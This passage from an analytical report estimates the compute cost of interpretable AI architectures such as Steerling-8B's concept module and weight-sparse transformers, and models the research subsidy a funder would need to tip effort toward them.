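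Its readable part is a concept module, which sits between an otherwise ordinary transformer and the output layer. The module rewrites the transformer's list of numbers for each position in the text as a sum of concepts, each with its own learned direction. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of every possible next word splits exactly into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

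The named concepts come from a library that Guide Labs built before training. Its software extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used those to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learns the unnamed concepts during training. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score. The remainder carries whatever the concepts miss.

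Madsen and colleagues found that 87.6% of the scores, by absolute size, passed through concepts before the model learned to follow instructions, and 89.3% did afterwards. These figures are easy to misread because they include unnamed concepts as well as named ones. Removing the part of the scores that bypasses concepts would automatically raise the share to 100% without helping anyone understand the model better. When the developers tried this on a smaller model, it lost too much capability, so even in this design, making the model more readable reduces its capability.

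The quality of the concepts is mixed. An AI judge rated how well each sampled concept's label matched the words that the concept makes more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. In a separate test of the library, human annotators saw a concept's most typical words but not its label. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent in 17%. Turning up a concept inside the model gives no clear advantage over asking for it in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads, turning up the concept scored 1.15 and prompting scored 1.16, although the prompting score comes from an earlier version of the model.

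A more basic limitation is that the module makes up only 4% of the weights. The other 96% form a dense transformer that selects which concepts to activate. A user can see that a concept such as "academic publishing" raised a word's score, but not how the model arrived at that concept. Keeping most of the model dense is probably the main reason the design is cheap.

### From a loss gap to a cost ratio

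To measure the effect of the module on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of small models, autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without the module. They gave each family four compute budgets. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller models more text so that total compute stayed within 15% of the target. They fitted a curve to the results at each budget to estimate the lowest loss that the budget could buy, and then fitted a power law through the four lowest losses:

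L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is loss, C is compute, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows. For autoregressive models, b was 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. For diffusion models, b was 0.053 without it and 0.072 with it. (The paper lists these exponents as negative.) Madsen and colleagues describe the change as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

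The same power law converts a gap in loss into a cost ratio. Suppose that an interpretable model has loss Lᵢ and an opaque one has loss Lₒ after training on equal compute. If both follow a curve with the same b, the interpretable model needs

k = (Lᵢ/Lₒ)^(1/b)

times as much compute to catch up. With b = 0.060, the exponent 1/b is about 16.7, so small differences in loss turn into large differences in cost. If the loss is 1% higher, catching up takes about 18% more compute. A 4% gap means about 1.9 times as much, a 5% gap about 2.3 times, and a 10% gap nearly five times.

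These conversions are probably too low for large models. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and the simple power law leaves this floor out. As models approach it, each further 1% reduction in loss takes more compute.

### Testing the claim of a small, fixed cost

Calculating k requires the constant a as well as the exponents, because k depends on how far apart the curves are, and the exponents describe only how steeply each curve falls. Two families could have identical exponents even if one needed ten times as much compute as the other at every scale.

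Even with a fixed change in the exponent, the extra compute the module requires varies with scale. If b is 0.070 with the module and 0.060 without it, the two curves converge and then cross. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they cross at the top of a thousandfold range of compute. At the bottom of that range, the model with the module would need about 2.7 times as much compute as the ordinary model to match its performance. Beyond the top, it would need less compute than the ordinary model, and its advantage would keep growing.

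Madsen and colleagues do not claim this, and they explain why the slopes mislead. The concept library is the same size in every model. In a model whose transformer has 10 million weights, the module accounts for about 89% of all weights, and most of the module is wasted. This raises the loss of the smallest interpretable models, and because the effect fades as models grow, the curve looks steeper. The comparison between families is also not entirely direct, because the developers gave the models with concept modules slightly larger budgets to keep the smallest ones usable.

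The estimates of the floor also seem distorted. For autoregressive models, the fitted floor drops from 1.86 to 1.19 with the module. Restricting the model can hardly make the text more predictable, so the drop most likely reflects the handicap of the small models. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals with and without the module overlap for both kinds of model.

The developers then used the small diffusion models with concept modules to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72. A fit that allows for a floor predicted 2.61, and a simple power law did much worse, predicting about 2.25. On the fitted curve for that family, the 4% error of the better fit is equivalent to training the model with little more than half of its compute. The error may come from the training run, in which the developers used a different mix of text and hid too many tokens in the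 later stages. It doesn't measure how much interpretability raises the loss, because the forecast was also for a model with a concept module. But an error this large means these fits could easily miss a gap of a few percent between interpretable and opaque models at this size.

### The comparison with other 8B models

Funders are most likely to be impressed by the claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of the six open models in the comparison. It did slightly better than LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), and much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

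The gap was wider after the models were trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, some of them harder, which is 26% below the 45.4% average for five of the same competitors. It was only 10% behind those five on the first set of tests. The change of tests may explain some of the increase, but "within 10%" does not describe the version that people would use as an assistant.

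More importantly, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept module, because the other models also differ from Steerling-8B in training text, methods, age and compute. If an opaque model trained by Guide Labs on the same text and budget would also have scored 51.6%, then k is about 1, but if it would have scored 60%, k is well above 1. The comparison with LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek suggests that the penalty is not enormous, but Steerling-8B benefited from newer and more carefully filtered text.

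Training an 8B diffusion model without the module, on the same text and with the same compute, would settle this. At that size, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers. The original run took 320 GPUs about 21 days, so a matched run would need about the same. For a funder considering a subsidy that might last for years, this would be a cheap way to remove a large uncertainty. Ideally, a group with no stake in the product would run it, since the favourable results come from the developer.

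Even a matched run would not account for the choice of diffusion. Most commercial models are autoregressive, so a customer who switched to Steerling-8B would be changing to diffusion as well as to an interpretable design. The losses of diffusion and autoregressive models can't be compared directly, because Madsen and colleagues calculate them differently. Diffusion helps to measure how much each word of a prompt mattered, because a model trained to fill in blanks has learned to handle missing words. A developer who needed only the breakdown into concepts could add the module to an autoregressive model, the kind that produced the exponents of 0.060 and 0.070.

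The sweeps leave out the resources needed to label the training text and build the library. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion weights, and running it once over 1.24 trillion tokens takes roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Other developers could reuse the existing library.

The other is the size of the library. With 33,000 named concepts, the module's share of the model shrinks as the transformer grows, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. This is better evidence than the fitted exponents that the overhead does not grow with scale. But they also hope to reach millions of concepts. The module stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million concepts would take about 8 billion weights, as many as the whole of Steerling-8B. If larger models need more concepts to describe what they have learned, the overhead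 may not shrink at all.

The evidence makes a low single-digit k plausible for the concept module, though nobody has measured it. A working assumption of k between 1.2 and 2 corresponds to a loss gap of about 1% to 4%. A cautious funder would also try k = 5, which corresponds to a gap of about 10%.

### Designs between the two

Some other designs have been compared with an opaque model, but the comparisons don't give a cost ratio. Barez and colleagues describe two projects that make attention sparse and leave the weights dense. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head gathers a little information from almost every earlier token, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how objects in a scene will behave, and penalised it for attending to more objects than it needed. They constrained the training to keep the model's loss level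 with that of a dense counterpart. Draye and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an already trained language model. After further training, each head attended only to specific tokens, and performance stayed close to the original.

Running such a model should therefore cost about as much as running the dense one, which puts k near 1 for users. The saving for research is less clear, because the language-model version requires training a dense model first. The method therefore adds to the cost of the opaque line and depends on its progress. It also shows only where information travels. The weights that process the information remain dense, and researchers still need post-hoc tools to explain them. A funder might reasonably class this work with the opaque line.

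Kolmogorov–Arnold networks change much more. Each connection has its own learned curve instead of a weight, and a person can plot the curve and sometimes replace it with a formula. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recovered known physical equations this way, but that training is more expensive than for standard networks and nobody has convincingly shown the design working at the scale of a large language model. Gao, Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Hou and colleagues, who found that the networks often needed much more computation, were unstable to train, and performed worse than standard ones as the models or their inputs grew. For this design, k is above 1 and seems to rise with size, whereas a temporary subsidy requires it to fall.

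### The range to carry forward

Designs that need less extra compute also make less of the model interpretable. A concept module may add little compute because it leaves most of the model's computation unchanged, while weight-sparse training needs so much because it changes every weight. If a run on the scale of Steerling-8B's, 21 days on 320 GPUs, were enough to train a dense model, and weight-sparse training still took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at that size, a weight-sparse model of the same capability would occupy the same GPUs for roughly 6 to 57 years.

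The gap a subsidy has to close therefore depends on what the funder wants to learn about a model. If the goal is to know which topics influenced an answer, k is perhaps 1.2 to 2, but if it is to trace how the model reached a decision in enough detail to predict when it will fail, k is 100 or more with the methods tested so far.

| Design | Cost ratio (k) | Largest scale tested | What becomes readable |
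|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000, for training and for running (researchers' rough estimate) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, Python code only | Individual neurons and connections, for simple tasks; three circuits worked out by hand |
| Concept module (Steerling-8B) | 1.2 to 2 (assumed, from a loss gap of 1% to 4%); 5 as a cautious case | 8 billion weights, 1.35 trillion tokens | The last step before the output; 88% to 89% of the scores pass through concepts, many of them unnamed |
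| Sparse attention added to a trained model | Near 1 for running; training needs a finished dense model first | An existing language model | Which earlier tokens each attention head uses |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Above 1 and apparently rising with size; no figure | Well below large language models | The curve on each connection, and sometimes a formula |

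## Test whether interpretability research builds on itself

Whether researchers stay with interpretable models once the gap has closed depends partly on δ, the state dependence of the research. Nobody appears to have estimated δ for AI research, or could do it well today. Even weight-sparse transformers have only one rough published estimate of their cost ratio, which is too few to show a trend. A funder can still work out which data to collect, and can use existing research to judge roughly where δ lies.

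### Three effects that look alike

People use "increasing returns" for several different effects. One is that a trained model may become easier to read as it grows, as weight-sparse transformers did when researchers made them wider without adding nonzero weights. This effect is a property of the models and gives past research no special value, because a laboratory with enough compute gets the benefit on its first attempt, even if it has never worked on interpretability.

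A shared tool also costs less per user as more people use it. If a second laboratory reused Guide Labs' concept library, the cost per laboratory would halve. By the hundredth user, the cost per user is so small that each additional user barely lowers it.

Tipping depends on state dependence, which means that earlier results in a line of research make new ones easier to reach. Shared tools can contribute to it. If somebody releases a trained model, a student can run an experiment in a week that would otherwise have taken months of training, and her result may suggest the next experiment. To separate state dependence from other effects, a funder should compare models of the same size, count the cost of each tool once, and check whether each new step still takes less effort than it would have without the earlier ones.

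### How economists measure progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple measure of how hard progress is:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / number of researchers

If this ratio is constant, a team of fixed size can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 model assumes this is true of both clean and dirty technology.

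Research on computer chips has become less productive over time. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or grown about 35% a year, but maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated in a 2017 working paper that research productivity for chips fell 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied, and in almost every measure of crop yields and medical progress.

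These declines are hard to compare, because some technologies improve much faster than others. The economists therefore fit

growth rate = c × A^(−β) × number of researchers

where A is the level of the technology, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology improves. They calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips this is about 7/35, or 0.2, and for the US economy it is 3.4. The formula implies that each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, which is about 15% more for chips and over ten times more for the economy.

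Diminishing returns work against tipping because they slow down whichever line is ahead. If β is the same in both lines, adding it to the model has the same effect as reducing δ by β, so the quantity that matters to a funder is δ − β. This makes a modest difference if β is similar to that of chips, but if it is similar to that of the whole economy, no plausible δ would be large enough for research to tip.

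### Applying the method to interpretable models

The natural measure of output is the cost ratio, k, at a fixed level of readability. If readability weren't fixed, a developer could lower k by making less of the model readable. The funder should also compare each year's interpretable models with the same earlier dense model. Otherwise k could rise because dense models had improved, even in a year when research on interpretable models went well.

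*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests comparing architectures by the share of a model's nonzero weights for which an AI system can write a short rule that correctly predicts when the weight matters. The funder could use this share to measure readability in weight-sparse transformers. It would understate the readability of a model with a concept module, which makes concepts readable but leaves most of the weights dense, so each family of designs needs its own measure. The funder would also have to use the same AI system every year. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four systems, the share varied by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger systems produced higher figures. A funder who upgraded the system each year would therefore mistake its improvement for progress in interpretability.

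Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the wages of highly educated workers. In AI, much of the spending goes to compute, so it is better to record researchers' time and experimental compute separately. Each researcher may also contribute less when many work on the same problem at once. The economists allowed for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 68%. This made the estimated declines about a quarter smaller, but nearly all of them were still present.

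Suppose a team spends 10 researcher-years halving the compute that a readable model needs, and then 12 researcher-years halving it again. The second halving took 1.2 times as much work, so β is about 0.26, close to the figure for chips. If the second halving had taken 100 researcher-years, β would be about 3.3, close to the figure for the US economy. A funder could therefore learn a lot from two halvings at fixed readability, but nobody has yet published even one for an interpretable design.

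### How much each line borrows

Better chips, cleaner training text and faster optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training) reduce the cost of both kinds of model. If they reduce both costs by the same proportion, k does not change. When a larger share of progress comes from these common advances, a researcher gains less by staying in one line of research, and δ is lower.

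The formula for partial state dependence that Hémous and Olsen use assumes that each line borrows from the other to the same extent. AI research is more lopsided, since a small new line has much more to borrow from a large old one. Let f be the weight of the opaque line's past progress in making interpretable research easier, and let g be the weight of the interpretable line's past progress in making opaque research easier. Extending the formula to unequal borrowing gives

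δ = 1 − f − g

A funder could estimate f by giving an interpretable design from three years ago today's text, optimizer and chips, and leaving the rest unchanged. If the complete modern design costs a quarter as much as the old one, and the partly updated design costs half as much, then half of the progress in proportional terms came from shared parts, and f is roughly 0.5. Removing anything that came from interpretable research from a modern dense model would give g. Both tests are approximate because they capture components that engineers can swap but miss ideas that researchers have absorbed.

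For current designs, f looks large. Weight-sparse transformers use the standard architecture, and Steerling-8B is mostly a dense transformer. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe B-cos language models, which replace a network's ordinary multiplications with ones that make it easier to see which inputs affected the output. Developers build these models by retraining a pretrained dense language model, so improvements in dense models give them a better starting point.

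Shared hardware can even widen the gap. New graphics processors that speed up only dense arithmetic help dense models more than sparse ones.

### Later studies that reuse the sparse models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's July 2026 study is good evidence that one result in research on interpretable models can lead to another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had shown what some weights do within a particular task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used the same sparse code model to ask whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text the model handles.

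The researchers first set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this undoes at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply undoes at most 25%. A rule that applies to over half of the text fails automatically, because otherwise "always" would pass. Finally, they test the best rule on ten text samples the language model never saw.

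In the sparse code model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The fairer comparison is between two small story-writing models that share an architecture, both built by another researcher, Drori. In those, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The study's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these stricter figures. The final test on unseen text lowered Pythia's rate substantially, since 12% of its weights seemed to pass when the researchers scored each rule on the passages it came from.

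Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also re-examined the circuit that closes quotations and found weights in it whose role depends on earlier text. In another part of the model, a neuron that seemed to detect digits turned out to have separate input weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These findings refine the earlier work, as one would expect in a field where results accumulate. They also show the value of a shared tool, since two researchers could study a kind of model that is very expensive to train relative to its ability.

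The study is weaker evidence of the kind of progress that closes the gap. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does, and most of the rules only check for particular words or characters. The study also doesn't make sparse models cheaper to train, though developers could try training for a higher share of readable weights.

Drori's sparse model bears more directly on cost. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe it as joining a sparse core to a dense output layer and losing less capability than a fully sparse model. This improves on the original design, but partly by making some of the model dense again, so we can't tell from capability alone whether k has fallen at fixed readability. Drori's own write-up is titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. If the readable circuits don't reflect how the model works, later researchers will have to redo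 some of the work they hoped to build on.

Concept bottleneck models, an older family of designs, predict from a list of named concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues trace their history from 2020 onward. In 2021 and 2022, researchers added side channels to recover information the list leaves out. A 2025 version for language models also trains the side channel to omit anything the concepts already cover, so that the model cannot bypass them. Each team worked on a fault that an earlier design had exposed, which is strong evidence of state dependence within this family.

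Progress can also be cumulative but very slow. Generalized additive models, which add up one plottable curve for each input, date from 1986. In 2013, researchers introduced a version that handles pairs of inputs, and a practical way to train it followed in 2019. These steps took 33 years, but a temporary subsidy needs research that builds on itself within a few years.

### Results that flow back to dense models

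Some of the best results from interpretable research make dense models easier to understand, which raises g. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built on Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' finding that sparse connections produce smaller circuits, and looked for a way to get sparse connections without training a sparse model.

Yan and colleagues' method takes a table of weights from a trained dense model and approximates it as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. A row of new units sits between the two tables, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to find the circuit for a task. When Yan and colleagues replaced single tables in this way, they needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods use to train their replacements, and they usually reached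 the same standard with fewer connections. They tested the method on models with up to 27 billion weights.

Research on opaque models received all of the benefit, though it had supplied only half of the idea, the factorization technique, which came from work on compressing ordinary models. A developer who can get small circuits from an existing dense model has less reason to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on a sparse one. The approximation still has to match the original model closely, and a small circuit is not necessarily understandable. But the study came out only nine months after the sparse models it drew on, so a funder should not expect discoveries from research on interpretable models to benefit only those models for long.

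Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have deliberately tried to make sparse models useful for understanding dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, as well as "bridges" that convert the internal numbers of each into those of the other. The training requires text predictions to stay good even when the computation passes through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. If bridges work well, a circuit in the small sparse model could help explain the dense one. That would be an excellent use of the research for a funder interested in safety, but it would make tipping less likely.

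### Counts of papers and researchers

The field of interpretability as a whole is growing. Going by *Whose Safety?*, its yearly output of papers may have more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work in each area, in full-time equivalents, and lists some of the year's output:

| Area of research, 2025 | Full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
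|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring of concepts inside models | 50–100 | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |

The review's 14 interpretability areas add up to about 380 to 930 people. The true number is probably toward the lower end, because the review counts some people more than once. For instance, it lists the same ten people under both pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability. The reviewers also say they spent only about two hours on each area.

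The review has no separate category for models that are interpretable by design, so its figures mainly describe post-hoc work, which belongs to the opaque line. The figures also cover only one year, so they cannot show whether the interpretable line is growing, let alone whether its researchers are becoming more productive.

Dividing papers by people would not help. It would make researchers in sparse coding look about nine times as productive as those in pragmatic interpretability, but the lists are incomplete, and auditing a large model may take far more work than writing a short paper. Paper counts also rise when researchers report problems. One of the 44 outputs on sparse coding, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, is a useful result but hardly a step toward cheaper interpretable models.

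### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a dense model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will match one concept. The method became central to post-hoc interpretability, and Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of weights.

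In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. "Downstream tasks" are practical uses of the features that SAEs find. The team also set out *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Arb Research describes this approach as choosing a concrete safety problem, applying simple tools and checking progress on a measurable substitute for the real task, instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.

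The team's decision is a warning about state dependence, because they had a large stock of earlier work to build on yet judged that their next year of effort was worth more elsewhere. The instability of the features may partly explain this. If two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different dictionaries, labels for one are of little use for the other, and researchers have to start again with every new model. Barez and colleagues include this instability among the method's known failures.

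Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that long investment in the field has brought little. In Bloom and colleagues' terms, this would mean that research productivity is low, β is high, or both. Low productivity alone makes a subsidy longer and more expensive. A high β is worse, because progress would slow further as the interpretable line began to catch up.

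Defenders of the field dispute the general conclusion. Vaintrob replied to sweeping criticism in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, and another 2025 post is titled *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Later work by Yan and colleagues gives the defenders some support. It reduced the data needed for a comparable replacement a hundredfold, which suggests that the field has not run out of improvements. Barez and colleagues also describe a long advance from inspecting individual neurons by hand to automated searches of large models, though they say methods for understanding AI have lagged behind its capabilities.

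For a funder of interpretable models, a more important reply is that sparse autoencoders explain dense models after training. Their problems arise partly because researchers have to guess which features a dense model uses, and a model built to be interpretable is meant to make that guess unnecessary. DeepMind's results could therefore support changing the architecture. But the team moved to simpler tools for dense models, and there is little sign that disappointed researchers turn to new architectures by default.

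Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is probably strongest as a warning about demand. In the economic model, researchers choose a line of research because somebody will pay for its results. If interpretability discoveries build on one another but nobody can use them, researchers will leave when the grants end, even if δ is high.

### Rival designs and divided effort

Research on interpretable architectures consists of several lines of work. Gao, Meng and colleagues call the literature fragmented, and the five families they describe share few components. For example, a better list of concepts does not help anyone decide which weights to set to zero, and a faster way to train sparse weights does not help with models built from plottable curves. A single estimate of δ for all interpretable research would therefore obscure the difference between a fairly high δ within each family and a low δ between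 families.

Starting a new family of designs can restore easy progress for a while. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar possibility for the economy, that research gets harder within each product but people keep inventing new products. They found that research productivity still fell overall. In AI, moving to a new design also gives up much of the old one's lead. If a funder split its money equally among five unrelated families, each would get about a fifth of the effort, and perhaps none would reach the tipping threshold.

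Some methods do work across model families. To see whether a task depends on a component, researchers replace the component with its average value. They developed this method on dense models and now use it on sparse ones. Tests of whether people can predict a model's failures could work for every design. Such methods help researchers compare designs, but they help post-hoc research just as much.

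### Competition for people

The people who build interpretable models learn their skills in post-hoc research. Arb Research lists Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who both co-wrote the weight-sparse transformer study, among the leading researchers in sparse coding, and it lists Heimersheim under reverse engineering. These researchers already knew how to find circuits and test explanations when they turned to sparse models.

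Few researchers work on interpretable architectures. Six people wrote the weight-sparse study and two wrote the follow-up on individual weights, while several hundred do post-hoc work on dense models. Moving 20 experienced researchers from post-hoc work to interpretable architectures could transform research on those architectures and would barely affect post-hoc work. In the short run, the two fields compete for the same people. Over a longer period, post-hoc work probably supplies more researchers to interpretable architectures than it takes from them, as long as new people keep entering interpretability research.

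A funder could test this by tracking whether researchers who move from post-hoc work to interpretable designs stay there. If they return to post-hoc work after one project, that would suggest the interpretable work gave them little reason to continue, although it might also mean they could not find a permanent job.

### AI research agents

AI systems that carry out research could change these estimates before a subsidy ends. According to Arb Research, company leaders' forecasts for fully automated AI research range from mid-2027 to 2035.

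If agents made researchers in both lines twice as productive, their relative productivity would stay the same, but both lines would advance faster. The opaque line would pull further ahead during any delay, and a subsidy that attracted enough researchers would close a given gap in about half the time. The effect on tipping depends on whether agents help one line more than the other.

Interpretability research has plenty of work suited to automation. Explaining one circuit in a weight-sparse model took about one researcher-day, and a sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's system writes and tests explanations without anyone inspecting each weight. This work also seems more productive on sparse models, because a much larger share of their weights have rules that pass testing.

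But the models that write these explanations are opaque. Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the rules in that study, and stronger models found more of them. Progress in the opaque line thus makes interpretable research easier, which raises f and lowers δ. Agents can also work on capability with very little supervision, because loss gives them an immediate score. The quality of an explanation is harder to check automatically. The companies that build the agents also work mainly on dense models. On balance, agents will probably speed up both lines and help the opaque one slightly more, unless a funder pays for good automatic tests of readability.

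### A judgement on δ

A reasonable working value for δ is 0.5, with a range from 0.2 to 0.8. This is a judgement based on the evidence on reuse and borrowing, not a statistical estimate. The table gives the assumptions, and its last column allows for diminishing returns as mild as those in computer chips (β = 0.2).

| Case | f: what interpretable research borrows | g: what opaque research borrows | δ | δ − β |
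|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The low case fits designs that start from a trained dense model and whose findings soon carry over to opaque architectures. The high case would require an architecture with its own training methods, and perhaps its own chips. Weight-sparse transformers probably belong near the middle. Most of their techniques come from ordinary transformers, but the methods for making them sparse and finding their circuits are specific to them, and later researchers have already built on both.

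The middle value passes the cautious standard of 0.43 for ε = 3, but not after the allowance for diminishing returns. If workers can move between lines, every case in the table allows tipping at ε = 3. At ε = 1.5, only the high case does, and not after the allowance. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on how readily users switch as on δ.

It depends even more on β, which no one has measured for AI. With δ = 0.5, ε = 3 and mobile workers, tipping requires β to be below about 0.83. This means each halving of an interpretable model's cost must take less than about 1.8 times as much research as the one before. β is well below that threshold for chips and well above it for the US economy as a whole.

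A funder could collect the missing data by requiring grant recipients to record their staff time and compute, keep their old training code working, and measure the cost of their current design each year against the same dense model and at the same readability. Independent researchers could then update the old designs one part at a time to estimate f. Three or four years of such records for one weight-sparse design and one concept module would not be enough to determine δ, but they should be enough to distinguish research that progresses like chip development from research in which each step is ten times harder than the last.

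## Calculate the subsidy rate and how long it must last

The subsidy has to be high enough for research on interpretable models to pay as well as research on opaque ones. It then has to last until interpretable models cost no more than opaque models of the same capability. Both calculations start from the cost ratio, k.

Nobody has the data to do this calculation properly for AI, so the worked example is only an illustration. It uses k = 2, the top of the working range for a concept module, and ε = 3, a value that economists have used for energy. It assumes that research is equally productive in both lines, that neither line builds on the other's advances, and that buyers pay nothing extra for readability. The cost of a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year for opaque models, which matches a recent estimate, and, by assumption, threefold a year for interpretable ones. Under these assumptions,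 the funder has to quadruple the private return to interpretable research at the start and can phase the subsidy out over slightly less than four years.

### From the cost ratio to the rate

In Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 model, a line's costs fall more slowly than its productivity rises. With α = 1/3, doubling productivity cuts costs by a factor of about 1.6. The cost ratio is

k = (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^(1−α)

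The condition for bringing every scientist over to the interpretable line then becomes, apart from a factor for progress within the current period,

1 + q ≈ k^(ε−1) × (ηₒ/ηᵢ)

This form is convenient because it doesn't require α, whose value for AI nobody knows. In the example, 1 + q is 2², or 4. If a research effort would earn $100 in the opaque line, the same effort would earn $25 in the interpretable line, so the funder has to add $75. The table gives the multiple, 1 + q, for other values, assuming equally productive research.

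| Cost ratio (k) | ε = 1.8 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4 | 512 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 25 | about 2 million |
| 10 | 6.3 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 40 | 10,000 | 10^18 |

At ε = 3, a concept module with a k of 1.2 to 2 needs a multiple between 1.44 and 4. Governments already subsidise some research at rates like these. Weight-sparse transformers, with a k of at least 100, need a multiple of 10,000 or more. Without the subsidy, researchers working on them would earn at most one cent for every $100 available in the opaque line. The funder would therefore be paying practically the whole salary, and the exact rate would hardly matter.

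Solving for k gives the largest gap that a given subsidy can overcome:

k = (1 + q)^(1/(ε−1))

| Multiple of the private return (1 + q) | Largest k at ε = 1.8 | Largest k at ε = 3 | Largest k at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 2 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 316 | 10 | 1.67 |

At ε = 3, a subsidy that doubles the return can therefore tip research toward interpretable models if they cost up to 41% more. At ε = 10, the same subsidy is enough only if they cost up to 8% more, and even a tenfold return is enough only if they cost up to 29% more.

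When customers can switch easily between models, a given gap is harder to overcome because few of them buy the more expensive one. But if switching is too hard, the subsidy may have no lasting effect. At ε = 1.8, research tips only if δ is above about 0.47, even when workers can move freely between lines. The low subsidy rates in that column don't help a funder if researchers go back when the subsidy ends.

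Acemoglu and colleagues' simulations seem to contradict this, because their best subsidy is lower and shorter at ε = 10 than at ε = 3. They chose the starting productivities to match the observed output of fossil and nonfossil energy. If users switch easily and clean energy still has a noticeable share of the market, clean technology can't be very far behind, so a higher ε gave them a smaller starting gap. The tables here keep k fixed instead, which is right for a funder who has measured k directly.

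### Checking the rate against the market

In the model, the earnings from research in each line are proportional to what users spend on that line. If research is equally productive in both lines, the required multiple is spending on opaque models divided by spending on interpretable ones. A funder could estimate this ratio from sales figures without knowing k or ε.

This lets us check the example against actual spending, and it fits poorly. With ε = 3, interpretable models should already take 20% of spending if k = 2 and 41% if k = 1.2, but their actual share is close to zero.

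ε may be higher than 3, since a k of 2 implies a share of only 0.2% when ε is 10. A simpler explanation is that nobody offers an interpretable model as capable as the leading assistants. For a customer who needs that capability, the cost ratio is effectively infinite, whatever it is for a model with 8 billion weights. Interpretable models of any size are also very new, so buyers may not have had time to try them. Unless newness explains nearly all of the shortfall, a multiple of 4 is too low.

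The factor that the short formula leaves out also raises the rate. It covers the case where each researcher expects everyone else to stay with opaque models, which would then be further ahead by the end of the period. In the 2012 energy simulations, where a period is five years and technology improves by about 2% a year, it adds about 3% at ε = 3. AI improves much faster. If researchers commit for a year at a time, and the cost of opaque models falls 2.5-fold in that year, the required multiple rises from 4 to 6.3. If they can reconsider every month, it is about 4.2. A funder who recruited a large group at once could avoid most of this extra subsidy, because each member would know that the others were switching too.

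### What is known about switching between AI models

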